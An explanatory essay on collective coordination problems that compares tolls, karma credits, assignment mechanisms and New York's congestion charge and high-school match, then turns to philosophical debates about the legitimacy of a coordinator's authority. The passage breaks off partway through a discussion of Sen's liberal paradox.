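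Suppose every driver values an hour at $20, so the toll is $15. Drivers on the fast road spend 45 minutes, worth $15, and pay the $15 toll. Drivers on the slow road spend 90 minutes, worth $30. The toll makes traffic optimal but leaves every driver worse off, because each trip now costs the equivalent of $30, or 1.5 hours, compared with one hour before the toll.

The gain is in the toll revenue, which comes to $11.25 per driver. If the coordinator divides it equally among all drivers, including those on the slow road, the cost of each trip falls to $18.75, or 0.9375 hours, which is the average travel time at the optimum. Everyone is better off than before. The refund must not depend on which road a driver took, or it would cancel the toll.

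A profit-seeking owner would set the same toll. When the toll is worth T hours, with T between 0.5 and 1.5, a share 1.5 − T of the drivers use the fast road. The owner collects T × (1.5 − T), which is largest at T = 0.75. The owner would then keep more than the whole gain, and drivers would be as badly off as under a toll without refunds. Polenakis and colleagues imagine an El Farol bar that learns to set its own prices for long-run profit, and they ask whether such pricing improves efficiency or "just extract[s] more surplus". In the two-road example, the profit-maximizing toll improves efficiency and also extracts more surplus from drivers.

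The coordinator also has to set the toll roughly right. On these roads, a toll worth less than half an hour changes nothing, because the fast road is still the better choice even when everyone uses it. A toll worth an hour sends half the drivers to the slow road and brings the average back to 60 minutes, the same as with no toll, and a higher toll makes the average worse. A coordinator who can see the traffic could find the right level by trial and error.

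### Drivers with different incomes

Tolls become less fair when some drivers can pay more easily than others. Suppose that half the drivers value an hour at $40 and the other half at $10, perhaps because they earn less. A quarter of all drivers must take the slow road, which takes 45 minutes longer. The lowest toll on the fast road that achieves this is $7.50, which leaves low earners indifferent between the two roads. High earners would pay up to $30 to save the same time, so all of them stay on the fast road.

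| | Cost of the trip without a toll | With a toll, no refund | With a toll and equal refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earner | $40 | $37.50 | $31.88 |
| Low earner | $10 | $15 | $9.38 |

Without refunds, high earners gain and low earners lose. With refunds, everyone gains, but high earners gain about $8 each and low earners about 60 cents. Only low earners take the slow road, whereas under a rotation everyone would take it every fourth day.

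Some researchers therefore propose charging in credits that people can't buy or sell, often called karma. In the same example, each driver could receive three quarters of a credit every morning and pay one credit to use the fast road. In the long run, nobody can use it more than three days in four, whatever their income. The average trip takes 56.25 minutes, the same as under rotation.

Unlike a rotation, this system lets drivers choose their slow days. Suppose an hour is worth $30 to a driver on three days out of four and $10 on the fourth. The slow road takes 45 minutes longer, so taking it on the $10 day costs the driver $7.50. If a coordinator picked the day at random, the cost would average $18.75.

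Credits have drawbacks too. If everyone is in a hurry on Mondays and relaxed on Fridays, the fast road is full on Mondays and half empty on Fridays unless the number of credits it requires changes from day to day. Each person must have only one account, and the coordinator must decide how many credits newcomers get. The ban on trade protects poorer drivers from being outbid, but it also stops a driver who would rather have $10 than a quick trip from selling credits.

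### How much of the saving each method keeps

The table compares the methods on the two pairs of roads. The largest possible saving is 15 minutes per driver when the slow road takes an hour and 3.75 minutes when it takes an hour and a half.

| Method | Share of saving, slow road 1 h | Share of saving, slow road 1.5 h | What drivers can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign everyone | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
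| Direct a quarter of the traffic | 75% | 100% | Three quarters choose freely |
| Direct a tenth of the traffic | 36% | 64% | Nine tenths choose freely |
| Advise detours up to 10% longer, if all comply | 33% | 0% | Anyone can refuse |
| Advise only what nobody gains by ignoring | 0% | 0% | Anyone can refuse |
| Charge the right toll | 100% | 100% | Everyone, at a price |
| Charge in credits, at the right price | 100% | 100% | Everyone, within a budget |

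A coordinator therefore does not need to command everyone on these roads. Advice alone works only as far as people accept longer trips for others' benefit, though they may not need to accept much. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled central routing with different degrees of concern for the social good and found that moderate concern was enough to save significant time.

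Tolls and credits achieve the full saving while letting everyone choose a road each day. But a toll's effect on each driver depends on the driver's income and on how the revenue is used, and the table includes only travel time.

### New York's congestion charge

New York City has charged drivers for entering Manhattan south of 60th Street since 5 January 2025. According to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an independent analysis of public data, cars with an electronic pass pay $9 at peak times and $2.25 overnight, while taxis and licensed for-hire cars can instead pay a smaller charge on each trip, which they collect from the passenger. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC* reports that the peak toll will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

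The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and the toll, reported the first year's results in a press release, the MTA's *ICYMI* (2026). About 73,000 fewer vehicles entered the zone each day, a fall of 11%, or 27 million fewer over the year. Weekday speeds inside the zone rose by 4%, and morning rush-hour speeds at the crossings into and out of it rose by an average of 23%. The toll raised more than $550 million after costs.

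These figures can't be compared directly with the saving on two roads, where the number of drivers is fixed and only their routes change. New York's toll also leads some people not to drive. Subway trips into the zone rose by 9% in the first year.

The fall of 27 million is measured against an estimate of how many vehicles would have come without the toll. Counts from the toll cameras don't depend on that estimate, but they only allow comparisons between tolled periods. SparkyData found that weekday entries between March and mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than in the same part of 2025, so traffic is not rising again. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and for-hire cars rose by 2%.

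The effect on speed is less clear. The city's yellow-taxi speed indicator fell to 6.5 miles an hour, its lowest reading on record. But SparkyData also cites a working paper that uses Google Maps data to estimate that the toll made traffic in the zone about 11% faster. Both can be true if traffic would have slowed even more without the toll. The evidence on air quality also conflicts. The MTA cites a Cornell study that found a 22% fall in fine-particle pollution inside the zone, but Warren (2026) reports in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that the city's health department found only minor effects.

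The money goes to public transport rather than back to drivers. Someone who switches to the subway may benefit from better trains, but someone who still has to drive gains only the time saved. According to the MTA, some drivers save as much as 15 minutes each way. For them, paying $9 to save half an hour a day is worthwhile if they value their time at $18 an hour or more. A driver who saves ten minutes a day would have to value it at $54 an hour or more.

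The toll has also survived a long legal fight. The Trump administration ordered New York to end it in 2025, and the state refused. In March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman ruled in the MTA's favour, and the US Department of Transportation appealed in June. *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) describes the two main arguments in the department's brief, that the dispute concerns a financial contract and belongs in a different court, and that a federal agency can reconsider and revoke an approval.

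At the end of November 2026, the appeal was still before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the toll remained in force. Meyer and Colon (2026), in *MTA Lawyer To Judge*, count nine other lawsuits that the MTA has successfully defended. The federal government has offered $100 million in grants to help other large cities reduce congestion. Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, reports that the announcement listed congestion pricing among the eligible programmes, but that the department later deleted those words from its website.

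Two suburban counties argued that the toll discriminates and that it unconstitutionally restricts motorists' right to travel, an argument closer to the complaint about dictators in KPR. The Second Circuit rejected both claims in July 2026, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*.

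## When people want different places

A toll or a credit scheme lets drivers in a hurry take the fast road while drivers with time to spare take the slow one. KPR leaves out such differences. Chakrabarti and colleagues assume that a given meal is worth the same to every agent, so all arrangements with one agent per restaurant are equally efficient. If tastes differ, every restaurant can be full while people get meals they don't like.

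Suppose that Amal, Bina and Chitra value lunch at three restaurants as follows, with 0 for going hungry:

| | Restaurant 1 | Restaurant 2 | Restaurant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Bina | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Chitra | 2 | 3 | 8 |

A coordinator who doesn't know the tastes of Amal, Bina and Chitra might queue them in the order Bina, Chitra, Amal and send them to restaurants 1, 2 and 3 respectively. If they all go to their favourites instead, Amal and Bina both choose restaurant 1 and one of them goes hungry.

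| Arrangement | Amal | Bina | Chitra | f | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue order | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Everyone goes to their favourite | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 17 |
| Best assignment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 25 |

The queue order feeds everyone but produces less value than an arrangement that wastes a third of the food. Rotating the order every day, as in the dictated solution, raises the average total to only 15.3. Chitra bears the loss because she likes the restaurant that nobody else wants, and the rotation takes her there only one day in three.

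After the collision at restaurant 1, Bina would gain by moving to restaurant 2, where she would get 8 instead of an even chance of 9, and her move would produce the best assignment. If Amal moved instead, Amal would gain slightly, getting 5 rather than an expected 4.5, and the total would be 22. If both move on the same day, they collide again at restaurant 2.

### What a coordinator would have to learn

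Under the queue order, Amal and Chitra would both gain by swapping restaurants. Economists call an arrangement Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Only two of the six ways to assign each person a separate restaurant are Pareto efficient, and both put Chitra at restaurant 3. A coordinator can find these two assignments from people's rankings alone.

Choosing between the two takes more information. Amal and Bina rank the restaurants identically, so the coordinator must know that Amal would lose 4 by eating at restaurant 2 instead of restaurant 1, while Bina would lose only 1. In a city with 1,600 people and 1,600 restaurants, the coordinator would need about 2.6 million values. The coordinator must also compare one person's values with another's. If Bina measured hers in units a fifth as large, they would be 45, 40 and 5, and the assignment with the highest total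 would have her at restaurant 1. Pareto efficiency doesn't require such comparisons.

People may also have reasons to lie. Suppose the coordinator picks the assignment with the highest total of reported values, and Bina says restaurant 2 is worth only 3 to her. The reported total is then 22 if she eats at restaurant 1 and 20 if she eats at restaurant 2, so she gets the restaurant she wants, gaining 1 while Amal loses 4.

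Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) describe in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* how Harvard College began assigning students to its residence houses in 1977. The college considered second choices only after it had dealt with all the first choices. A student whose favourite house was popular could therefore do better by listing a less popular one first, and administrators believed that many students did so.

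### Hayek's objection

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) raised a more basic problem, which is that the facts a planner needs are scattered among many people, and no one mind has them all. He thought experts might be able to collect scientific knowledge, but not "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. Statistics lose such details because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

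That person also needs to know how their choice affects everyone else, and Hayek argued that people can get this information from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, although few know why. Prices could do the same for lunch. If the values in the example are sums of money, an extra charge of between 1 and 4 at restaurant 1 would send Amal there and Bina to restaurant 2. The owner could find the right charge by raising it until only one of them came, without asking either what they thought of restaurant 2.

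But prices favour people with more money. Hylland and Zeckhauser therefore study cases where money is unacceptable, such as places in student housing or on committees. One reply to Hayek in these cases is that assigning places is a much smaller job than planning an economy. A coordinator can ask people which places they prefer, and they don't have to explain why.

The reply works less well when circumstances change quickly, which Hayek considered the main economic problem. A labourer who learns at eleven o'clock that the foreman wants everyone back early can choose a nearer restaurant, but a list he filled in last week won't reflect this. People may also answer carelessly. Hylland and Zeckhauser expect that some would lump together everything below their top three choices, but think little would be lost, since these people probably care little about the differences.

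### Picking in turn

A coordinator can remove most of the incentive to lie by letting people take turns choosing the place they like best among those still free. Economists call this serial dictatorship. If Chitra, Bina and Amal pick in that order, Chitra takes restaurant 3, Bina takes restaurant 1 and Amal gets restaurant 2, for a total of 22.

Nobody can gain by lying, because the order is fixed in advance and nothing a person says affects what the people ahead of them take. On their turn, they can only lose by passing over the place they like best among those still available. People can therefore safely give their true rankings to a computer and let it pick for them.

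The result is also Pareto efficient. The first person already has their favourite, so any change would hurt them or leave them where they are. The same then applies to the second person, given what the first has taken, and to each person after that.

Picking in order is unfair to people at the back, who get what nobody else wanted. Drawing the order at random gives everyone the same chance of each position. In the example, the total is 25 when Amal picks before Bina and 22 otherwise. Each happens half the time, so the average is 23.5. No rule that uses only rankings and treats people with identical rankings alike can achieve a higher average here, because it must give Amal and Bina equal chances of getting restaurant 1.

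A random order can still leave people envious before the draw. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, give an example with three people, retold here with restaurants. Dipak slightly prefers restaurant 1 to restaurant 2, Esha slightly prefers 2 to 1, and neither cares for 3. Farid wants 1, would be almost as happy with 3, and doesn't care for 2. Dipak gets a restaurant he likes in four of the six possible orders and Esha in five, so Dipak would rather have Esha's chances than his own. His chances are worse because Farid also wants his first choice. Connor and colleagues prove that nobody values another person's chances at more than √2, or about 1.41, times their own.

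### Dividing up the chances

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proposed a rule called probabilistic serial, which removes this envy. The rule treats each place as a cake that represents the whole chance of getting it. Everyone starts eating the cake they like best, all at the same speed, and moves to their next choice when a cake runs out. Each person stops after eating one cake's worth in total. Someone who has eaten a quarter of a cake has a 25% chance of that place, and a lottery then picks an assignment in a way that gives everyone their chances.

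Dipak and Farid finish restaurant 1 together when each has eaten half of it. Dipak then joins Esha at restaurant 2, which soon runs out, and all three finish on restaurant 3.

| | Ranking | Chances of 1, 2 and 3 with a random picking order | Chances of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipak | 1, 2, 3 | 50%, 17%, 33% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| Esha | 2, 1, 3 | 0%, 83%, 17% | 0%, 75%, 25% |
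| Farid | 1, 3, 2 | 50%, 0%, 50% | 50%, 0%, 50% |

Dipak and Esha now have the same 75% chance of a restaurant they like. But Esha can raise her chance to 83% by falsely claiming to prefer restaurant 1. She then eats a third of it before it runs out, followed by half of restaurant 2, which nobody has started yet. She gains from the lie if restaurant 1 is worth more than three quarters as much to her as restaurant 2.

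*Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2025) cites findings that a person can gain at most 50% by lying about their preferences under probabilistic serial, and nothing when there are enough copies of each place. With many copies, a person's chances of getting each place are also nearly the same under probabilistic serial as under a random picking order.

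Neither rule accounts for how strongly people prefer one place to another. Hylland and Zeckhauser give an example in which three people rank three positions in the same order. Two of them value the positions at 100, 10 and 0, and the third at 100, 80 and 0. Because the rankings are identical, either rule gives everyone a one in three chance of each position, worth 36.7 to the first two people and 60 to the third. All three would do better if the third person took the middle position for certain and the others tossed a coin for the best one, which would raise their expected values to 50, 50 and 80.

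Hylland and Zeckhauser's own proposal finds this arrangement by simulating a market:

1. Each person gets the same budget of tokens, which are worthless outside the scheme, and states how much each position is worth to them.
2. A computer sets a price for a chance at each position. For each person, it then buys the combination of chances that they value most among those they can afford.
3. It adjusts the prices until people's chances of each position add up to exactly the number of places there.
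4. It draws an assignment that gives everyone the chances they bought. Separate lotteries wouldn't work, because two people could win the same place.

In the example, each person has a budget of one token. The best position costs two tokens, the middle one costs one and the worst is free. The third person buys the middle position, and each of the others buys a 50% chance of the best one. Nobody envies anyone else's chances, because everyone could have bought them with the same budget. The tokens resemble the credits in the road example, except that the computer spends everyone's tokens at once.

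In small groups, people can gain by misstating their values. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe three people who all value the best position at 100 and the worst at 0, but value the middle one at 90, 60 and 10. The person who values it at 60 can raise their expected value from 53.3 to 55.0 by claiming it is worth about 77, which raises the price of the middle position and lowers the price of the best. In a version with 81 people and 27 places in each position, a person with the same values would lose by lying. The prices can also be hard to compute. According to Garg and colleagues, the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

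| Rule | Efficiency | Fairness | Is it safe to be truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking in a fixed order | No swap can help everyone involved | Poor, since early pickers have the advantage | Always |
| Picking in a random order | No swap helps afterwards, but everyone might prefer other chances | Equal treatment, with some envy | Always |
| Probabilistic serial | Best possible judging by rankings, but not by strength of preference | No envy | Not in small groups |
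| Equal-budget market | Nobody's chances can improve without someone else losing | No envy | Not in small groups |

No design can avoid the tradeoff entirely. According to *A characterization of strategy-proof probabilistic assignment rules* (2025), Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no rule can always make honest reporting each person's best choice, treat equals equally and be efficient based on how people rank the places. *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation* (2020) reports that Zhou proved a similar result in 1990 for efficiency that also accounts for how strongly people prefer each place.

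*Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2026) shows that the tradeoff can even leave places empty when people would rather have nothing than a place they dislike. Suppose that four people share three restaurants, each of which can serve one person. The first person prefers restaurant 1 but will accept 3, the second prefers 2 but will accept 3, and the other two prefer 2 but will accept 1. If the first two people pick before the others, they take restaurants 1 and 2. The others refuse restaurant 3, so it stands empty. Sending the first person to restaurant 3 would have let one of the others eat at restaurant 1. This happens in one sixth of the possible picking orders.

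Basteck and Ehlers prove that every rule that is truthful, treats equals equally and leaves no beneficial swaps has a case in which a person and a place they would accept each go unassigned at least a sixth of the time.

None of the fair rules guarantees the best total of 25 for Amal, Bina and Chitra. Probabilistic serial and the equal-budget market both give Amal and Bina equal chances of restaurant 1, as a random picking order does, so their average total is also 23.5. Reaching 25 every time would require Bina to give up her chance of restaurant 1 and get nothing in return.

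### New York's high schools

In 2003, New York City began assigning students to high schools centrally, based on their stated preferences. *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) compares admissions before and after this reform. Under the old system, students applied to up to five of more than 600 programmes, and each programme made its own offers. Schools could see where a student had ranked them, and some advertised that they would consider only students who ranked them first.

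The result resembled KPR. After the first round of offers, 18% of students held two or more, while 52% had none. Students with several offers had to turn some down before schools could offer those seats to others, and the system allowed only three rounds. The central office then placed 37% of students itself, usually near their homes.

Under the new system, students rank up to 12 programmes, and a computer runs a procedure called deferred acceptance:

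1. The computer sends each student's application to their first choice.
2. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Priority can depend on grades, on where students live or on a lottery.
3. Rejected students apply to their next choice. The programme compares them with those it has provisionally accepted, and may drop some of these to make room.
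4. The process stops when no rejected student has another programme to try. Each student then gets at most one offer.

Unlike in Harvard's system, a student loses nothing by ranking a popular school first. If it rejects them, their second choice will still consider them on equal terms with students who ranked it first. The guarantee is weaker for students who want more than 12 programmes, the most they can list. About a fifth of students listed all 12.

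In its first year the computer placed 82% of students in the main round, and the share whom the central office had to place fell to 11%. The share who enrolled in a public school other than the one assigned fell from 18.6% to 11.4%, and the share who left the city's public schools fell from 8.5% to 6.4%. In the second year, the main round placed 87%.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also simulated the new procedure with some of the old restrictions. When they limited students to five choices, about a quarter were left without a place. When they allowed 12 choices but only three rounds of proposals, about half were. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the computer running many rounds of offers and rejections quickly.

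They then used the rankings of 69,907 students to estimate how much farther a student would be willing to travel for one school than for another, which let them express the value of an assignment in miles. The table compares several assignments with one that sends everyone to the nearest school that has room.

| Assignment | Average gain per student | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest school with room | 0 miles | 0% |
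| Old system, if students used it as well as possible | 6.7 miles | 35% |
| New coordinated match | 15.2 miles | 80% |
| Coordinated match without the guarantee that truth is safe | 15.3 miles | 81% |
| The same, also overriding schools' priorities | 15.9 miles | 84% |
| Highest total value | 19.0 miles | 100% |

The nearest-school assignment needs little more than students' addresses, which a central office already has. It ranks at the bottom, which supports Hayek's view that officials know too little about what people want, but the 80% shows that they can learn a lot by asking. Students travelled 0.7 miles further on average under the new system, so they were getting schools they considered worth the extra distance.

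Every group that Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues examined gained on average from the reform. Assuming that students ranked schools truthfully under both systems, the average gain was 10.6 miles. Staten Island residents gained 22.6 miles and Manhattan residents 5.1. Students with low maths scores gained more than those with high scores, but white students gained more than Black or Hispanic students, partly because of the large gains in Staten Island. The students most likely to have been left to the central office under the old system gained most. Their state exam scores also improved, and their graduation rate rose by nearly 10%.

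These results come from comparing two consecutive years, not from an experiment. The city was opening new small schools at the time, although Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found little change in the schools' average achievement or in who applied. Two of the researchers had helped design the new system. The figures in miles depend on their model of what students want, but the fall in the number of students without an offer does not.

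New York thus combined central computation with individual choice at a modest loss. Keeping truth-telling safe loses an estimated 0.1 miles per student, and respecting the schools' priorities loses another 0.5. Only a coordinator who knew how strongly each student felt and ignored the schools' admission criteria could gain a further 3.1 miles. The equal-budget market could in principle use some of that information. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) extends it to schools with priorities, but in this version the benefit of lying disappears only as the number of students grows.

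Families also give up some freedom. They can no longer hold several offers while they decide, and principals have less discretion to admit a student who turns up and asks for a seat. Central assignment suits schools because one list settles where a student will go for years, but labourers who want a different lunch each day would have to send the coordinator a new list every morning.

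## Whether an assigned place can be legitimate

New York's families gave up some freedom of choice, and most got better school places in return. KPR researchers object to central assignment even when it feeds everyone. Ghosh and Mukherjee, in *Kolkata Paise Restaurant (KPR) Problem*, count the rotation among the most efficient solutions but call it unacceptable because agents really decide each evening "in parallel or democratically". Biswas and colleagues contrast a "dictated society" with "democratic" ones in which individuals choose for themselves.

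"In parallel" and "democratically" mean different things. Voters mark their ballots separately, but the result binds them all, including those who lost. KPR agents also choose separately, but they make no joint decision. A city could vote democratically for a rotation that leaves nobody any choice of lunch, and an autocrat could let people eat wherever they like without making the city democratic.

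The word "dictator" combines the complaints that people have no say over the rule, that they have no say over their own place, and that the coordinator could abuse its position. An arrangement can resolve one of these complaints without resolving the others.

| Arrangement | Say over the rule? | Choice of one's own place? | Room for favouritism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinator writes a new list every morning | No | No | A lot |
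| A coordinator announces one fixed rotation | No | No | Only in the starting order |
| People vote for a rotation and draw lots for the start | Yes | No | Very little |
| A coordinator lets people pick in turn | No | Yes, from what is left | In the picking order |
| An elected council imposes a toll | Through representatives | Yes, at a price | In the exemptions |
| Everyone chooses separately | No common rule | Yes | None |

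Abuse is probably the easiest problem to prevent. A fixed rotation leaves the coordinator nothing to decide after the first day, and labourers can check that their restaurant number rises by one each morning. Without such a rule, the coordinator could send friends to the best restaurants every day while keeping f at 1.

Even a rotation leaves the coordinator some discretion. Santos-Lang and Homan point out that a government running one would have to adjust it as players come and go, and to judge which players are able to follow it. It could also use that judgement to punish people who disobey. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. On this view, a coordinator with unlimited discretion makes players unfree even if it treats them kindly.

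### Authority as a way to coordinate

Philosophers of law ask much the same question about the state. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the normal justification thesis, is roughly that an authority is legitimate for you if you would do better, by the reasons you already have, to follow its directives than to judge each case yourself. Leslie Green, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority*, gives doctors' advice as an example. Patients have to let it replace their own judgement, because they can't benefit from a doctor's knowledge if they second-guess it.

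The KPR coordinator seems to pass this test easily. Labourers already have a reason to eat lunch, and they eat every day if everyone follows the list, compared with 63% of days if everyone chooses at random.

But Raz's thesis doesn't apply where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Marriage is an obvious case. To use this exception, a critic of the dictated solution would have to argue that the same is true of choosing where to eat lunch, which is hard if the restaurants are equally good and the labourers only want to eat.

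Robert Paul Wolff argued that accepting any authority means giving up one's moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) examines this argument alongside Raz's answer. Green replies that promises also involve surrendering judgement, and that anarchists need promises to replace the state. Surrendering judgement on small matters can leave people more time for the decisions they care about.

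Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, argues that a group can coordinate only by "unanimity or authority". His example is a river that people could keep pure, use as a sewer, open to polluters who pay a fee, or open to limited pollution. If a quarter of the population favours each scheme and acts on it, none produces significant benefit. People who will never agree on the best scheme therefore need to accept some procedure as settling the matter.

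If the restaurants are equally good, the labourers have no reason to prefer any of the N! arrangements, but they all have to follow the same one. Ten labourers have 3,628,800 to choose from. If each picked one at random and followed it, they would in effect be choosing restaurants at random, and f would be 0.65. If the labourers in a large city split into four equal groups, each following its own unrelated arrangement, f would be about 0.68.

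### Whether a convention would be enough

A group can settle on one arrangement without giving anyone a right to command. David Lewis explained how in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls the framework he founded the received view. For Lewis, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if people follow it because they expect others to, and would have followed an alternative if others had. Driving on the left is an example, and so is any arrangement that puts one agent in each of N equally good restaurants, once the agents expect one another to stick to it.

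Green doubts that cooperation needs as much deference to authority as Raz's argument suggests, because the law can solve some cooperation problems by giving people information or changing their incentives. The restaurant game supports Green when the restaurants are equally good. Agents who know which restaurants were empty yesterday can fill the restaurants in a city of 1,600 in about eight days without obeying anyone. Even a coordinator who arranges everything doesn't need a right to command. Ghosh and Mukherjee write that the planner "requests (or orders)" everyone to form a queue. A request works as well as an order, because each agent does best to comply if all the others do.

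Raz replied to such criticisms that people must also recognise that they face a coordination problem, and know that others recognise it. Regan (1990), in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of “Obey”*, agrees that governments help with this but denies that it makes their commands reasons for action in themselves. An official announcement matters because it makes one arrangement stand out. According to Regan, Raz virtually admits this when he allows people to ignore a practice that a government tries to start but that doesn't catch on. Likewise, if everyone else ignores the coordinator's list and chooses at random, the restaurant it assigns to you is no better than any other.

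An agent also has much the same options whether an arrangement comes from a coordinator or from the agents' own learning. Either way, a meal is certain at one restaurant and has a one-half chance at many others. If people lose freedom by following a coordinator who cannot enforce assignments, it must be because they are obeying a command rather than because they have fewer options.

Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, gives a reason to think it does. He argues that when people obey a binding command, responsibility for what they do passes to the person who gave it. This threatens their liberty, which he understands as the ability to take responsibility for one's own actions. On this account, labourers who use the list as information about where to find a free meal keep their liberty, while those who follow it as an order lose some, even though both groups get the same meal.

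### When somebody has to eat at the worst restaurant

Finnis agrees that the simple coordination problems of game theory don't explain why law has authority, because once a solution stands out, nobody has a motive to depart from it. He thinks Green (1983), in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good*, criticises only this simple version. In real disputes, some people would rather have no scheme than any of those on offer.

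When restaurants are ranked, someone can have good reason to follow an arrangement and still be worse off because it exists. Suppose that 99 restaurants serve meals worth 10, one serves a meal worth 6, and the coordinator's list never changes. The person assigned to the worst restaurant has no reason to leave it, because going to another would give them only half a chance of a meal worth 10, which is worth 5 on average. But if everybody chose at random instead, that person would get 6.3 a day on average. Their compliance alone therefore doesn't show that they consent to the list.

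With a rotation in KPR, everyone gets an average of 9.96, so burdens and benefits balance within a single game. Finnis justifies law by a similar kind of fairness, spread over a much wider range of activities. He imagines a farmer who thinks a ban on polluting the river is unwise and who loses money by it. Finnis argues that the farmer should still obey, because the same legal system protects the farm from damage and makes buyers pay for the produce. Other people accept burdens from which the farmer benefits.

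The assignments even out only over a full cycle, though, and Raz's test applies to each person separately. In the city where 100 restaurants serve meals worth 100 down to 1, a labourer who stays for the full cycle averages 50.5 a day, compared with about 45 in the equilibrium without a coordinator. A visitor who stays for one week and happens to get the seven worst restaurants averages 4, while nobody in the equilibrium without a coordinator would expect less than 34. By Raz's test, the same coordinator using the same list could have authority over the labourer but not over the visitor.

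Quigley (2023) argues in *Against Deference to Authority* that coordination alone can't establish authority. A tyrant can coordinate people through harsh punishment, and a gang can enforce some useful practices without being legitimate. The coordinator who reserves the best restaurants for friends is a mild example. If the best meal is worth less than twice the worst, nobody gains by disobeying on a given day, so the arrangement needs no enforcement. It is unjust even though it is efficient.

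Quigley also objects to Raz's idea that a legitimate directive excludes some of the reasons people have for disobeying it. Laws have to be simple enough for everybody to follow, so they are sometimes wrong in cases that an ordinary person can recognise as exceptions. In Quigley's example, a pandemic rule forbids travel between districts, and you have a sick relative who can't get proper care and lives a few streets away in another district. The rule is reasonable, and you aren't an expert on pandemics, but staying at home seems wrong. If you have to consider in each case whether the rule applies to you, it no longer replaces your judgement.

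Labourers would face similar cases. A labourer whose assigned restaurant has closed without notice could break the rule by going to someone else's, but would only be competing for a meal that someone would have eaten anyway. A labourer who knows that a colleague is ill at home could go to the colleague's restaurant and eat a meal that would otherwise be wasted. Quigley suggests treating obedience to legitimate laws as a habit, which people follow without deliberating until something unusual makes them think. Such a habit would let the labourer eat the colleague's meal and still spare everyone a decision on ordinary days.

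### An equal say

Supporters of democratic authority think a rule's legitimacy also depends on how it was made. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people who disagree about their shared rules can publicly treat one another as equals only by giving everyone an equal say. Someone who then ignores the decision puts their own judgement above everybody else's. On this view, a rotation that people voted for can bind them in a way that an identical rotation from an unelected coordinator can't.

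If people vote directly on who eats where, however, the result is unstable. Suppose Amal, Bina and Chitra all rank the restaurants in the same order and are assigned to 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Bina and Chitra can outvote Amal to move up one place each and send Amal to the bottom. The next day, Chitra and Amal can do the same to Bina, and the day after that, Amal and Bina can do it to Chitra, which restores the original arrangement. In a city of N people, each motion would pass by N − 1 votes to 1. Finnis cites Arrow's theorem, which implies that any fair method of combining people's preferences can lead to cycles like this. The cycle is harmless and even fair here, because the daily votes produce the same rotation as the rule that Dhar and colleagues designed for agents without a coordinator.

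A vote on a permanent rule could be much less fair. In the city of 100 restaurants, 51 people could vote to rotate among the best 51 restaurants and leave the other 49 people to share the rest. The majority would average 75 a day and the minority 25, whereas rotating everyone through all the restaurants would give each person an average of 50.5. Finnis makes a similar point using the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's result that the people a vote directly affects can be in the minority every time. So equal votes don't guarantee equal average payoffs, and a city that wanted both would have to rule out some proposals before the vote.

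Requiring everyone's consent would protect the 49. But Green notes that unanimity is a very bad way of making ordinary decisions, because it takes a great deal of negotiation and lets a few people block what almost everyone wants. Consent theorists therefore usually require it only for setting up the political community, which can then make decisions in some other way.

It is also hard to say what counts as consent. John Locke thought that merely travelling on a country's roads was enough. Green objects that people do such things without meaning to take on any obligation, and often have no feasible alternative. The same is true of labourers who eat near their work because they can't afford the fare elsewhere.

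### Sen's theorem on liberty

Another possible argument against assignment is that efficiency itself conflicts with liberty. The economist Amartya Sen proved a result of this kind in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which many people considered obscene, and two men, a prude and one who enjoys such books. Either the prude reads it, the other man reads it, or nobody does.

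| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | He reads it himself | The other man reads it |
| The other man | The prude reads it | He reads it himself | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt the other man. The other man thinks that reading it would do the prude good. Now apply two principles:

1. Each man decides whether he himself reads the book. The prude would rather that nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody" beats "the prude". The other man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "the other man" beats "nobody".
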